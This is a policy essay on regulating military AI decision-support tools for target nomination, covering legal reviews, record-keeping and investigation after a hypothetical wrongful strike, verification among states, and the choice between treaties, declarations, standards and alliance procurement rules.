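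The other differences between aviation and military AI are more serious. Pavlin pointed out that aviation engineers know how their systems work and can calculate much of their behaviour in advance, whereas AI relies on statistics. A targeting system also faces an enemy who studies its weaknesses and adapts to them, unlike the weather an aircraft flies through. Aviation became safer partly because airliner failures are hard to miss, so investigators could count and examine the accidents, but an armed force may bomb the wrong house and never learn of it. A certificate for a nomination tool should expire after a fixed period and list the conditions tested, because fewer known accidents will show whether certifying it was a mistake.

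### What national rules cover

The main American rules on legal review apply to weapons. The Lieber Institute's *Gaps and Seams in the Law of Armed Conflict* cites Directive 5000.01, which requires the Pentagon to review weapons and weapon systems it intends to acquire, and an Army regulation that implements the directive. Directive 3000.09 requires reviews of autonomous and semi-autonomous weapon systems, including modified ones. A target-nomination tool that is separate from the weapon does not clearly fall under any of these rules. An older US Army definition quoted by Buchan limits a weapon system to components with a "direct injuring or damaging effect", which would exclude a list of targets.

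In June 2026 President Trump directed the armed forces to adopt AI faster (Weaver, 2026, *Trump orders military to accelerate use of artificial intelligence*). The following month, Tan was still calling for the Pentagon to update its definitions of autonomous weapons (2026, *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*). A clearer definition would help with systems that can switch modes, but would not by itself cover software that only advises.

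Britain has two sets of requirements. As a party to the Protocol, it reviews weapons, means and methods of warfare, even when another country's forces already use the equipment. The Ministry of Defence also issued a directive in November 2024, *Dependable Artificial Intelligence in Defence* (JSP 936), which applies to AI across defence, so a nomination tool needs assurance whether or not it legally counts as a means of warfare. But the directive is internal policy, which the ministry can change on its own.

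Australia's 2024 guide to legal reviews allows a reviewer to approve a system with conditions on its use. It also extends the review of an autonomous weapon over the weapon's whole life, from first idea to service. Decision-support systems need review throughout their life at least as much, because suppliers can change the software every month.

The drafts in Geneva followed the weapons-based approach. In August 2026 the ICRC urged states to keep provisions on testing autonomous weapons in "realistic and variable operational environments". Negotiators could apply that wording to decision support almost unchanged, adding that the tests must involve the people who will use the system, working in the time they will have. The British directive's scope is a better model than that of the American rules, because it does not depend on whether the software counts as a weapon. A duty with that scope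 could borrow much of its content from Australia, which uses conditions and reviews systems throughout their life.

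## Keeping records, investigating harm and showing compliance

A legal review can limit an analyst to 40 files in an eight-hour shift, but without records nobody can tell whether the unit kept to the limit. Records matter even more after a wrongful strike, when investigators have to establish what the software recommended and how people responded.

### What to record

An order and a signature show who authorised an attack. To reconstruct a decision made with machine advice, investigators also need:

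- the data the system used, where each item came from, and when someone or something last observed the facts
- the version of the model and its settings, including the score at which it nominates a target
- the output itself, with any warnings
- what each user had on screen, what they opened and for how long
- every change to the file or the settings, and who made it
- every approval, refusal or delay, with the person's reasons

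The system should record most of this automatically, because staff who fill in a form after a strike may remember the evidence as stronger than it was. A person has to record the reasons, and must do so before the attack. If officers choose them from a menu, every file may end up with the words "military objective confirmed". Officers can instead take about a minute to write a sentence, in their own words, stating which fact makes the target lawful. Investigators can then test that claim.

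Storage is a small obstacle. If a staff reviews 1,000 files a day and each record takes 20 megabytes, a year's records take up 7.3 terabytes and fit on one commercial hard drive. Drone video takes far more space, but an armed force should still keep all available footage of a nominated site for a fixed period. If it kept only what its analysts watched, it would lose any footage they should have watched but didn't.

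Armed forces can also make tampering detectable. A program computes a short code, called a hash, from each entry and the hash before it, so that changing an old entry changes every later hash. If a unit sends its latest hash to an outside inspector each night, the inspector can later check whether anyone has since rewritten the log. The inspector learns nothing about the log's contents from the hash, but cannot use it to check that an entry was true when someone made it.

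### A strike on a flour store

Suppose the brigade bombs the warehouse at three on Friday morning and it turns out to hold flour. The bomb kills four night workers and two people in the flats across the road. The log contains these entries:

| Time | Entry | What investigators learn |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Monday 09:00 | The operations chief lowers the score needed for nomination from 80 to 70, with the reason "too few targets" | Who changed the criteria, and why |
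| Thursday 14:02 | Model version 4.2 scores the warehouse 74 and cites three reports of shells | The system would not have nominated the warehouse under the old setting |
| Thursday 14:02 | All three reports come from one phone call, intercepted 19 days earlier | The file had one old source that looked like three |
| Thursday 15:20 | An analyst opens the file for four minutes but does not open that morning's video of people carrying sacks | Evidence against the nomination was available |
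| Thursday 15:24 | The analyst changes "possible depot" to "depot" and gives no reason | Everyone who read the file later saw more certainty than the evidence supported |
| Thursday 17:40 | The legal adviser spends six minutes on the estimate of civilian deaths | The adviser examined proportionality but not what was in the warehouse |
| Thursday 18:05 | The commander approves the strike because it "stops the guns for three days" | The commander took the shells for granted |

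The log also shows that the analyst handled 60 files that shift, which left eight minutes for each instead of the 12 assumed in the legal review.

Because the unit kept version 4.2 and its data, investigators can rerun the nomination. When they count the phone call once instead of three times, the score falls from 74 to 58. Either the old setting or a correct count would have kept the warehouse off the list. If the supplier had replaced version 4.2 and kept no copy, nobody could have established this. A language model's answers vary, so investigators would also need the original text.

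The log cannot show why the analyst didn't open the video. The analyst may have been in a hurry, trusted the score or not cared. The log also cannot show whether anyone read a file that was open. Investigators would have to interview the analyst, but the log would let them ask about a particular video and label change. With only the signature, they would probably have focused on the commander and missed the operations chief.

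### Opaque output and shared responsibility

The repeated phone call is an easy fault to isolate. Even when nobody can explain a score, investigators can find out how often the system erred in similar cases and whether its users knew this. That is often enough to judge whether relying on the system was reasonable.

Opacity is a bigger problem in a criminal trial, where prosecutors generally have to prove intent or, in some courts, recklessness. An officer can say that the score was convincing and that nobody could have known it was wrong. Blanchard and Bruun warn that a person may become "a passive approver of system recommendations", and it is hard to prosecute passive approval as a war crime. A record showing that the officer took four minutes and didn't open the video weakens this excuse, but it doesn't prove that the officer knew the score was wrong.

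States disagreed about whether to address opacity when the GGE discussed its draft on 3 September 2026. The draft still called for autonomous weapons to be "traceable". According to the United Nations transcript, Israel's delegate objected that it was unclear what standard the word set or how it related to IHL. The United States also preferred to delete the sub-paragraph, though it was willing to work on the concepts. Pakistan's delegate could not see how anyone could ensure accountability without traceability. The adopted text does not include the word. A rule on decision support could meet Israel's objection by listing the records an armed force must keep, which would be much clearer than requiring a system to be traceable.

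The other obstacle is the number of people involved. In the flour store case, the supplier's engineers let the software count one call three times, the operations chief lowered the threshold, the analyst strengthened a label and the commander approved the strike. Stop Killer Robots' *Box V* (2026), a statement to the GGE, argues that meaningful responsibility and accountability require meaningful human control over weapons. Decision support may spread control across so many people that none of them has enough to feel responsible for the result.

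Login records only partly solve this. In *Law at the Speed of AI*, Blycha, Myint and colleagues (2026) point out that current technical protocols can establish that an AI agent, a program that chooses and takes actions without a person approving each one, exists and had permission to act. The protocols can't establish who is legally responsible for the agent or on what legal authority it acted. The paper proposes registering every AI system to an identified person or organisation, with limits on its authority that software checks each time it acts. The register might name the defence ministry for the brigade's tool, which would help the victims' families know whom to claim against, but investigators would still need the log to find out who lowered the threshold.

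### What the law requires after a strike

Under Additional Protocol I, a party to a conflict is responsible for everything its armed forces do and may have to pay compensation for violations. Customary law has a similar rule for states outside the Protocol. A state can be liable for the flour store even if no individual committed a crime, for instance if its staff failed to take a feasible precaution. If the staff had checked properly and still been wrong, there might be no violation, and the families would depend on voluntary payments.

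Commanders must prevent breaches by their subordinates and, where necessary, suppress and report them. They are also responsible for a subordinate's breach if they knew of it, or had information that should have revealed it, and did not take feasible measures to stop it. This doctrine is hard to apply to decision support, because software is not a subordinate and an analyst's honest mistake is not a crime. Records can still warn commanders of problems, and a commander who receives weekly figures showing shorter reviews and more wrong nominations, but changes nothing, will struggle to argue later that the precautions were adequate.

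States must investigate war crimes that their forces may have committed, a duty that Henckaerts and Doswald-Beck regard as customary law. But a strike based on an inaccurate file may look like an accident from the start, so nobody investigates whether it was one.

The GGE on LAWS nearly filled this gap for autonomous weapons. Under its December 2025 draft, states "must" have "effective internal mechanisms for the investigation, reporting and appropriate action" after incidents that may involve violations of IHL. In September 2026 the chair removed the words on investigation, reporting and action. According to a United Nations transcript, he wanted to keep the essence "without dictating or interfering in internal matters". Britain's delegate noticed that the sentence no longer specified what the mechanisms were for, and suggested adding "addressing incidents".

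The delegates also argued about the verb. Russia wanted states to be merely "encouraged" to have such mechanisms, while Panama wanted to keep "must". According to the United Nations transcript, the American delegate explained that the United States accepted "must" only for existing legal obligations and did not consider this one of them. Britain and South Korea supported the American alternative, "need to". Negotiators who propose a duty to investigate for decision support can therefore expect some states to treat it as new law.

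A neighbouring paragraph, on preventing and suppressing violations, raised the question of where that duty applies. Türkiye wanted to limit it to a state's own territory because the meaning of "jurisdiction" is contested. That limit would exclude most of the relevant uses of decision support by a state that fights abroad. South Korea suggested that the duty cover states' own use of the weapons. This would work much better, because the duty would still apply after the brigade crossed a border, wherever the servers were.

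Adapted to decision support, the December draft's provision might read:

*If an attack in which a State used a decision-support system may have harmed civilians unexpectedly, the State shall preserve the records, appoint investigators from outside the chain of command, correct any fault they find and warn every unit that uses the system.*

This clause takes effect when there is unexpected harm, even if no one suspects a violation. But it works only if the armed force learns of the harm. The force should therefore have to accept reports from relatives, hospitals and journalists, who often know before the military does who was in a building.

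### What suppliers can promise and what they can see

A ministry can obtain much of this through its purchase contract. The contract can give the ministry ownership of the logs in a format it can read without the supplier's software. It can also require the supplier to keep every model version for ten years, report faults that other customers discover, and make engineers available to investigators. None of these terms requires the supplier to hand over source code. They take time to negotiate, though, and the research that UNODA summarises examines how states are changing their procurement to adopt military AI faster.

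Suppliers can also restrict what customers do with their products. In February 2026 Anthropic refused to let the Pentagon use its models for mass surveillance of Americans or fully autonomous weapons. The Pentagon wanted to use the models for any lawful purpose and moved to designate the company a supply-chain risk, and Anthropic went to court. The dispute showed how much pressure a large customer can apply. A usage policy can also have the same gap as the Geneva text, since neither of Anthropic's limits would stop a model from suggesting targets to an officer who approves them.

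Enforcing such limits depends largely on where the software runs. In August 2025 The Guardian and its partners reported that an Israeli intelligence unit was storing recordings of Palestinians' phone calls on Microsoft's cloud. Microsoft examined its own business records, without reading the customer's data, and found evidence for parts of the report. In September it cut off the unit's access to some services. The Guardian reported that the unit had moved the recordings within days of the first article, so the cutoff came too late to prevent much.

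That May, Microsoft had said it could not see how customers used its software on their own servers. Companies have similar trouble seeing how their software is used on classified networks, which may be why Anthropic's chief executive did not know what part, if any, Claude had played in the strike on Minab. A company that publishes a model for anyone to download has even less control. Reuters reported in 2024 that researchers linked to China's army had adapted Meta's Llama model, although its licence prohibited military use.

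A contract can also prevent a supplier from acting. In October 2025 The Guardian, citing leaked Israeli government documents, reported that Israel's cloud contract with Google and Amazon barred them from suspending its access even for breaches of their terms of service. Supplier policies are therefore a useful extra safeguard for services the supplier hosts, but a poor substitute for duties on the state, which has the full record and decides who may see it.

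### How other states could tell whether a rule is followed

Foreign governments will not normally see that record. An armed force has good reason to keep it secret, because it reveals sources, methods and often private information about civilians. States have four main ways to give each other some assurance of compliance without disclosing all their records.

Publishing national policy is the easiest step towards showing compliance. If a state announces that its reviewers handle at most 40 files a shift, its parliament and soldiers can hold it to that figure, and allies can ask about it. The announcement does not show whether reviewers keep to the limit on a busy night. Policies are also hard to compare when each government uses its own terms. The United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties to the Convention* records Austria's warning about "a myriad of national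 approaches and interpretations" for autonomous weapons. A common questionnaire would make policies on decision-support systems easier to compare.

States can also share their methods of legal review. In its December draft, the GGE on LAWS encouraged voluntary exchanges, with allowances for national security and commercial secrets. A small state with few weapons lawyers could learn how others plant errors in a test or decide when an update needs a new review. But a government can share a good method and still ignore its results, so these exchanges do more to improve reviews than to prove that states carry them out.

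At a consultation in January 2026, a participant pointed out that the Geneva draft borrowed from the treaty banning cluster munitions but left out its reporting and transparency duties (Acheson, 2026, *CCW Report, Vol. 14, No. 1*). A similar duty to report incidents involving decision-support systems would need careful design, because a simple count of errors would make states that investigate and report honestly look worse than those that do not. Suppose two states each carry out 1,000 attacks. One investigates 200 of them and reports 12 wrong targets, while the other investigates none and reports zero. Readers can interpret those figures only if the states also report how many attacks they carried out and how many they investigated. Outside groups that count strikes from public sources could then check the totals.

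Inspection would give the strongest assurance and is the hardest to obtain. Software is harder to inspect than a chemical plant, where inspectors can look for tanks and take samples, because an administrator can change a setting an hour after they leave. Nightly hashes of the records would partly solve this. Inspectors could choose 50 sealed records at random, ask the state to open them in a secure room, and check that they match the hashes. If a tenth of all records lacked a reason for the approval, a sample of 50 would have a 99.5 per cent chance of including at least one of them. With a separate hash for each part of a record, the state could hide an informant's name and still let inspectors verify the rest. The method would not detect a second system that the state never logged.

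Inspection is harder politically than technically, because no major military power lets rivals read its target files. Additional Protocol I created a permanent fact-finding commission, which began work in 1991 and can investigate only with the consent of the states concerned. It did not receive its first case until 2017. Inspection among allies that share software and targets is more realistic, because they already exchange secrets and each has reason to want to know about the others' mistakes.

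Sceptics object that if nobody can verify compliance, rules constrain only those who choose to follow them. An army that spends 15 minutes reviewing each target needs five times as many reviewers as one that spends three, and it may lose battles to a rival that promised to do the same but cheated. The Soviet Union, for example, joined the 1972 convention banning biological weapons, which had no inspectors, and secretly ran a very large biological weapons programme for years afterwards.

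The usual reply is that much of IHL has never depended on inspection. Armies train commanders to weigh civilian deaths against military advantage, lawyers advise on that judgement and courts occasionally review it, although no foreign official watches it being made. The CCW's 1995 protocol on blinding laser weapons has no inspection system either, and armies have not made such lasers a regular part of war. That comparison is limited, because blinding lasers offered little military benefit, whereas fast targeting offers a great deal.

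The strength of the objection depends on how much a duty hinders the state that follows it. It has force against caseload limits, which slow down the side that obeys them. It has much less against dated evidence, tests with planted errors and logs, because these help an army avoid mistakes such as bombing a flour store while the enemy's shells stay intact. A state can gain from keeping these records even if its rivals keep none. If someone accuses it of bombing the flour store deliberately, it can open the record of that strike alone, show that the hash matches, and let others see what its officers knew.

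## Choosing the forum and the legal form

An army can benefit from keeping good records even if its rivals keep none, but other governments can hold it to a record-keeping duty only if it has accepted that duty in an international text. When Blanchard and Bruun compared the options for regulating military decision support in June 2025, no multilateral forum was dedicated to the subject.

Two months earlier, the scholars Marta Bo, Ingvild Bode, Jessica Dorsey and Elke Schwarz had warned that current frameworks do not deal with the risks these systems pose to IHL and human judgement, according to the Asser Institute's *Experts urge immediate safeguards on military use of AI Decision-Support systems* (2025). They asked states to reassert human legal and cognitive reasoning in military decisions, and to recognise how subtly the software influences people. They also wanted more discussion in United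 Nations bodies such as the General Assembly's First Committee, which handles disarmament. The institute presents this as a call for urgent regulation, but none of the three steps is a treaty or a standard that an inspector could apply, so states would still have to choose a forum and a legal form.

### Joining the weapons talks or starting new ones

States could add decision support to the talks on autonomous weapons. Delegates there already know the problems of human-machine interaction, and much of their text on human judgement would carry over. A single forum could also deal with systems on the boundary between decision support and autonomous weapons. If the brigade's nomination tool can send drones after 30 seconds unless an officer objects, the same negotiators could decide whether it counts as decision support or a weapon, and ensure that a rule covers it either way. Blanchard and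 Bruun add that states would save much of the cost of setting up a new process.

The main drawback is that most decision-support systems do not fit the mandate, which covers "emerging technologies in the area of lethal autonomous weapon systems". The group has mostly declined to treat AI as essential to such weapons, whereas concerns about decision support are largely about AI and the data behind it. Blanchard and Bruun expect the group either to take up only the few decision-support systems that most resemble weapons, or to widen its agenda so far that the discussion becomes superficial. Widening the mandate would also require every party's consent, and in November 2026 the parties could not agree on the word "negotiate" even for the weapons themselves.

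Weapons talks also leave out most questions about human rights and data. In the invented district where a system screened 10,000 people to find 200 combatants, the armed force had to collect information about 9,800 people it had no right to attack. The rules on attacks do not settle whether it may record their phone calls, how long it may keep the recordings, or whether the police may search them after the war. Human rights law addresses surveillance, but governments disagree about how far it binds them abroad and in wartime. Blanchard and Bruun also point to the Geneva Conventions' rules on prisoners of war and the protection of civilians, which matter if the same software helps decide whom to detain. Civilian AI laws do not settle these questions either, because the European Union's AI Act exempts systems used exclusively for military purposes and the Council of Europe's 2024 convention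 on AI excludes national defence.

A separate process could include these questions from the start. It could learn from regulators in health care and law enforcement, who already deal with software that advises professionals, and avoid ways of framing the debate that have held up the weapons talks. Blanchard and Bruun suggest that it could take place in the First Committee, at the REAIM summits, or in a working group under the GGE.

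A separate process would take longer, because negotiators would first have to agree on what it covers. The weapons group, established in 2016, adopted its working characterisation only in 2026. Small foreign ministries would also have to send experts to another set of meetings. The two processes might produce conflicting rules. If the text on decision support required 15 minutes of review for each target, while the text on autonomous weapons let an officer approve a group of 50 vehicles at once, an armed force could connect its nomination tool to drones and follow the looser rule. Blanchard and Bruun want separate processes to exchange findings so that their rules match, but the two texts would also need to define the boundary between decision support and autonomous weapons in the same way.

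A third possibility is to write only general rules for military AI and expect them to influence decision support as well. Negotiators would avoid a long argument over definitions, and their text would still apply when staff use the same language model to summarise reports and suggest targets. But Blanchard and Bruun expect such rules to be too general to deal with the particular risks of decision support. An armed force could claim that the 20-second approvals reported from Gaza meet a promise of "appropriate human involvement".

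### The case for relying on existing law and national policy

Some governments, including Russia and the United States, argue that new binding rules on autonomous weapons are unnecessary because existing law is enough, as Al-Monitor (2026) reported in March. The same reasoning extends to decision support, because existing law applies to every attack. National policy can also be far more specific than a treaty. Britain's directive on dependable AI already applies, and the defence ministry can revise it as soon as the technology changes. A treaty might also hold back software that could protect civilians.

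Another American objection to a treaty on autonomous weapons, as summarised by Breaking Defense (2023), is that it would hamper useful, even life-saving, technology in the countries that obeyed it, while ignoring the dangers of faulty algorithms outside automated weapons. The second part of this objection is a good argument for rules on decision support.

National policy is weak because a government can change it alone. The American teams that work to prevent civilian harm had shrunk before the strike on Minab, and other governments could not point to any specific international commitment to keep those teams. The fact that existing law was in force in Gaza and Iran is a weaker reason for a new text, because a government that breaks old rules may also break new ones. A better reason is that states disagree about whether existing law requires a person to make the legal judgements, and no national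 policy can resolve that dispute.

Blanchard and Bruun do not choose among their three approaches. They think the similarities and differences between the two kinds of system could justify any of them, and that the choice will depend on political and institutional will. Recent votes and summits give some idea of how much there is.

### What the CCW decided in November 2026

The CCW's Seventh Review Conference opened in Geneva on 16 November 2026 and ended in the early hours of 21 November. It gave the GGE two more years, but no mandate to negotiate a treaty on autonomous weapons. The Japanese news site 日本時事新聞 describes the adopted final document, CCW/CONF.VII/11, in *自律型兵器、法的拘束力ある規制の交渉入りに合意できず* (2026).

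Under that decision, the group must draft an instrument by consensus, but its legal nature remains open. The group will examine how existing IHL applies to the weapons, which measures would help states implement it, and whether states need to codify or develop the law further. Its report must recommend a legal form, including whether the parties should adopt the text as a binding protocol. According to CCW (2025), the previous mandate was to formulate "a set of elements of an instrument". The group has therefore moved from preparing elements to writing the instrument itself.

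The group has ten days of meetings a year, or 20 in total. In 2027 it will meet from 1 to 5 March and from 30 August to 3 September. Its chair will brief the parties at their meeting from 10 to 12 November 2027, and the group will report to their 2028 meeting.

Several governments had wanted to move faster. *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes* (Løvold, 2026) reported that Elmer Schialer, the Peruvian ambassador due to chair one of the conference's committees, proposed 15 negotiating days a year and a draft protocol by 2028. Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama asked for 25 days in 2027 and a draft protocol that same year.

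The United States wanted a non-binding document instead, with a first version by the end of 2029 and a report to the next review conference in 2031. It argued that states could apply such a document without waiting for ratification and could revise it as technology and military practice changed. It also said that nobody had shown a need for new legal limits. According to Jurist, Russia argued that existing law already governs the technology.

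Brazil, Belgium, Ireland, Norway and Switzerland (2025) submitted a joint statement to the parties on behalf of 44 states, including France, Germany and Peru. The signatories said they were "ready to move ahead towards negotiations within the CCW". The statement used the term "an instrument", so a government could support it without promising to accept a binding treaty. By September 2026, more than 70 states supported using the group's elements as a basis for negotiations, according to Automated Decision Research's *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026).

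Britain was not on the list of 44. In 2022 it proposed a document on how existing IHL applies to autonomous weapons, which is closer to the new mandate than a treaty would be. Japan told the UN in 2024 that it wanted effective rules rather than legally binding provisions. It also said it was important to include every relevant state, especially those with advanced technology.

*Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026) describes how the text changed during the last night. Supporters of a treaty first gave up the "protocol", then accepted an instrument with binding and non-binding elements. At about two in the morning, the draft still contained the words "negotiate" and "prohibitions and restrictions". Russia reportedly objected to both. By half past three, "elaborate" had replaced "negotiate", and "prohibitions and restrictions" was gone. Løvold openly favours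 a treaty, but the wording of the final decision matches the reported result. Switzerland, which presided, called the outcome a "significant step forward", while the ICRC regretted the lack of a clear and immediate negotiating mandate.

This decision does little directly for decision-support systems, since the mandate still concerns lethal autonomous weapons. But the conference endorsed the elements the GGE had adopted in September. According to 日本時事新聞, these include measures against automation bias and biased data, so drafters can cite them as ideas the parties have already accepted by consensus. Delegates could also use the 2027 sessions to record whether paragraph 25, the group's characterisation of autonomous weapons, covers software that only supplies data to a weapon.

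The consensus rule gives every party a veto over the group's recommendation in 2028. Stop Killer Robots (2026) describes a partial way around this. Any party can propose a protocol under Article 8 of the Convention, and if a majority (at least 65 parties) agrees, the UN must convene a negotiating conference open to all states. Jurist cites the campaign's count of 98 states that support a binding instrument or are open to negotiating one, though some of them may not vote for a conference. But states adopted the Convention by consensus in 1980, and Article 8 requires the conference to adopt a protocol in the same manner, so one opponent could try to block the result there too.

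The CCW is having trouble even with routine business. In 2025 the parties skipped their general debate and finished their annual meeting in 31 minutes, as Reaching Critical Will recorded. The 2026 conference never adopted its agenda or rules of procedure. A state that wants rules on decision support soon would be unwise to rely on the CCW alone.

### The General Assembly, REAIM and the Political Declaration

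The General Assembly votes by majority, so a few opponents cannot block a resolution. On 29 October 2026 its First Committee called on the CCW's parties to "advance to negotiations on an instrument on lethal autonomous weapons systems". The vote was 163 to 5, with nine abstentions. Belarus, Israel, North Korea, Russia and the United States voted against, and China abstained. Despite this support, the word "negotiations" was dropped in Geneva three weeks later. Such resolutions show how much support a proposal has, but they do not oblige states to negotiate.

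Resolution 79/239 of December 2024 is more relevant to decision support. The Assembly affirmed that international law applies to military AI at every stage of a system's life. It also asked the Secretary-General to collect views on military AI, focusing on areas other than lethal autonomous weapons. Targeting software is among the most important of those areas. The four scholars and the ICRC sent their recommendations in reply. Only Russia and North Korea voted against the resolution.

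A successor, resolution 80/58 of December 2025, provided for three days of informal exchanges in Geneva in 2026. Such exchanges do not produce rules, but a majority in the Assembly could set up an expert group on decision support, with human rights and data in its mandate, without the CCW's approval. Such groups usually work by consensus, so states might regain a veto at that stage, but the subject would at least have a forum.

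The REAIM summits have no such formal obstacles, because each government chooses whether to endorse the outcome. At the second summit, in Seoul in September 2024, about 60 countries, including the United States but not China, endorsed a *Blueprint for Action*. They agreed that people remain responsible for the use of military AI and that armed forces should maintain appropriate human involvement.

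The third summit took place in A Coruña, Spain, in February 2026. Reuters reported that 35 of the 85 countries attending endorsed its declaration of 20 principles. The 35 included Britain, France, Germany, the Netherlands, South Korea and Ukraine, but not the United States or China. The principles cover clear chains of command, risk assessment, testing and training. An adviser to the process told Reuters that some governments were uncomfortable about endorsing more concrete policies. If so, even a voluntary text loses supporters as its commitments become easier for an inspector to check, although the American decision not to endorse the declaration may also have influenced others.

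The *Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy* comes closest to the subject. The United States launched it at the first REAIM summit and issued a revised version in November 2023. It expressly counts decision-support systems among military AI capabilities. Endorsing states undertake to train the people who use or approve these capabilities to understand the technology's limits and reduce the risk of automation bias. They also promise to test the capabilities rigorously and keep auditable documentation.

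By late 2024, 58 states had endorsed the Declaration, though China and Russia had not. It has no expiry date, so its commitments formally still stand, but its standing is now weak because it depended on American sponsorship. The United States has since declined to endorse the 2026 REAIM text and ordered its forces to adopt AI faster. The states that still support the Declaration could reuse its wording in a text that does not depend on the United States.

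The ICRC also presses for limits in other forums. Three days after the Geneva conference, its president told the UN Security Council that no weapon, technology or method of war should put the conduct of hostilities beyond human control (Spoljaric 2026, *ICRC president*). "Technology" and "method" are broad enough to include targeting software, but the Council was holding an open debate, not drafting rules.

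### Comparing five legal forms

A forum can produce more than one kind of text. The General Assembly could open treaty negotiations or call for a voluntary declaration, and a group of allies could agree on purchase conditions without involving the UN. The legal forms differ in whom they cover, how detailed they can be, how soon they take effect and how easily states can revise them.

| Legal form | Coverage | Detail | Speed | Ease of updating |
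| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Treaty protocol | States that join | As much as states will accept, including figures in an annex | Several years | Difficult |
| Political declaration | States that endorse it | Usually general | Months to two years | Easy, though supporters may drop out |
| Agreed interpretation of IHL | States that accept the reading | Moderate, and limited to what existing law can support | One to three years | Moderate |
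| Technical standard | Suppliers and ministries that adopt it | High for displays, tests and logs | About three years | Regular revision |
| Alliance procurement rules | Members and their suppliers | High | Months, from the next contract | Easy at each renewal |

A **treaty protocol** is the strongest commitment, and it can set numerical limits. The CCW's 1996 protocol on mines has a technical annex that covers anti-personnel mines scattered by aircraft or artillery. At least nine in ten must destroy themselves within 30 days, and no more than one in 1,000 may still work after 120 days. Negotiators could use a similar annex to set the minimum share of errors that reviewers must catch. The United States, Russia, China and Israel all joined the mines protocol.

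Speed is a bigger problem. A CCW protocol takes effect six months after 20 states have accepted it. States adopted the protocol on blinding lasers in October 1995, and it entered into force in July 1998, two years and nine months later. The parties have not yet agreed even to discuss a protocol on decision support. If they adopted one in late 2028 and it took as long, it would take effect in the second half of 2031. By then, a supplier that updates its software every month would have released more than 50 new versions since the 2026 conference.

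States can move faster if they negotiate outside the CCW. In October 1996 Canada invited governments to conclude a treaty banning anti-personnel mines, and 122 of them signed it 14 months later. The United States, Russia, China and Israel have never joined it, although they accepted the weaker CCW protocol. Supporters of a separate treaty on decision support would face the same choice between a stricter text and wider membership. The mine ban was also simpler because it prohibited an object. A treaty on decision support would mostly have to regulate how staff work, so it would depend more on each army's willingness to change its habits.

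A **political declaration** is quicker than a treaty, and governments can endorse it without ratification. It can also include states that would refuse a treaty for reasons unrelated to its content. But a new government can ignore it with few consequences, as the American declaration shows.

Voluntary texts that mix existing duties with good practice can also make the duties seem optional. In March 2026, Stop Killer Robots (2026) objected to a Geneva draft that listed measures states might take "in addition to their legal obligations". The list included weapons reviews, which Article 36 already requires of many states. A carelessly worded declaration on decision support could likewise make checking a target sound optional. Drafters can prevent this by listing existing duties, such as precautions in attack, separately from new commitments, such as tests with planted errors.

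An **agreed interpretation of IHL** records how states understand rules that already bind them. The Montreux Document of 2008 did this for private military and security companies. Seventeen states, including the United States and China, restated the relevant law and added more than 70 good practices. More than 50 states now support the document. It is not legally binding, but its first part lists duties that already bind states under existing law. A similar document on targeting software could list what a commander must know before relying on a target nomination.

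This form works only where governments agree on the law. Israel and the ICRC would not sign the same sentence on whether a person must judge proportionality, unless it were vague enough for each to read it their own way. A group of states could publish the stricter reading, that a person must do so, without Israel. It would not bind Israel, but it would commit those states to a public position, and their courts and military lawyers could use it. The danger is a weak compromise, because if 60 states agreed that approval by "a human operator" is enough, armies would cite that sentence for years.

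**Technical standards** suit matters on which engineers need precise instructions, such as how to display the date of the last observation or how to count wrong nominations in a test. International standards usually take about three years to write, and their publishers review them regularly. Suppliers often sit on the committees, which adds expertise but lets companies influence the requirements they must meet. A committee can define how to measure the error rate, but governments should decide what rate is acceptable. Standards are voluntary until a law or contract requires them.

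**Alliance procurement rules** are the fastest of the five. In March 2025 NATO bought a version of the Maven Smart System from Palantir, and said the process had taken only six months from stating its requirements. A condition in such a contract could apply to several armies at once. Palantir might then offer the required features to other customers, since maintaining two versions costs money, but those customers would not have to use them.

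NATO's members have also accepted principles that the larger Geneva group could not agree on. Their 2021 AI strategy includes "explainability and traceability" among its principles of responsible use. The United States accepted these words in NATO but preferred to leave traceability out of the Geneva text. One likely reason is that governments will accept more in a text agreed with allies with whom they share secrets than in one that rivals could use against them.

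NATO's rules bind only its members, so they do not cover Israel, Russia or China. Procurement rules are also limited because they bind suppliers rather than commanders. A contract can require Palantir to log how long an officer has a file open, but it cannot make a general give that officer 15 minutes with it. Allies would have to put such conditions in their joint targeting doctrine, the common guidance their staffs follow when planning attacks.

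### Which form could carry which requirement

No single legal form suits every requirement for decision support. A protocol that specified screen layouts would soon be out of date, and a technical committee has no authority to decide who must judge whether a strike is lawful. The table matches each requirement with the instrument that could establish it soonest without losing its substance, and lists what would make it stronger.

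| Requirement | Start with | What that text would contain | Strengthen with |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Scope | Political declaration | A definition that covers software that singles out or ranks targets, or recommends how or when to attack them | The same definition in a protocol |
| Reserved judgements | Agreed interpretation of IHL | A person judges each target and the expected civilian harm, with outside information and time to consider it | A protocol, and alliance doctrine on review times |
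| Design | Technical standard | The source and date of each item of evidence, and warnings about untested conditions | Contracts that make the standard compulsory |
| Testing | Alliance procurement rules | Independent tests with planted errors, using the staff and review times of real operations | A standard for test methods, and a treaty duty to test |
| Records | Alliance procurement rules | Automatic logs that the ministry owns, and copies of every model version | A treaty duty to preserve records and investigate harm |

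Scope should be defined first because the other texts need to use the same definition. If a procurement rule defined it more narrowly than the declaration, a supplier could avoid the contract's tests by relabelling its output. The 35 states that endorsed the A Coruña declaration could adopt a common definition without waiting for the talks in Geneva. They should invite the CCW's chair to the discussion so that the definition fits paragraph 25.

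Reserved judgements are the hardest to place. An agreed interpretation would help states that accept the ICRC's reading of the law, or something close to it. A state that denies that the law requires a human determination would be bound only by a treaty it joined, and it is unlikely to join one. A protocol would still be worth having for governments between these positions, which might accept a clear duty if their allies did. Because the law requires care in every attack, the interpretation should present the judgement itself as an obligation. It could list minimum review times as good practice, since existing law does not set any.

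The ban on scores that combine civilian harm with military advantage belongs with reserved judgements, even though it concerns what appears on the screen, because it rests on a legal argument about who may weigh one against the other. If a standards committee wrote the ban, its members would be settling that argument, and a supplier could ask them to reverse their decision at the next revision.

Rules on design, testing and records can start with the ministries that already buy this software. For testing, a ministry can write a contract that withholds payment until reviewers have caught enough planted errors. A standard can then make results comparable between allies, and a treaty can later oblige the state to keep testing after the contract ends. The treaty comes last because a duty to test would have little effect without an agreed method. Negotiators could also use the results from a few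 years of contracts to judge which figures are realistic.

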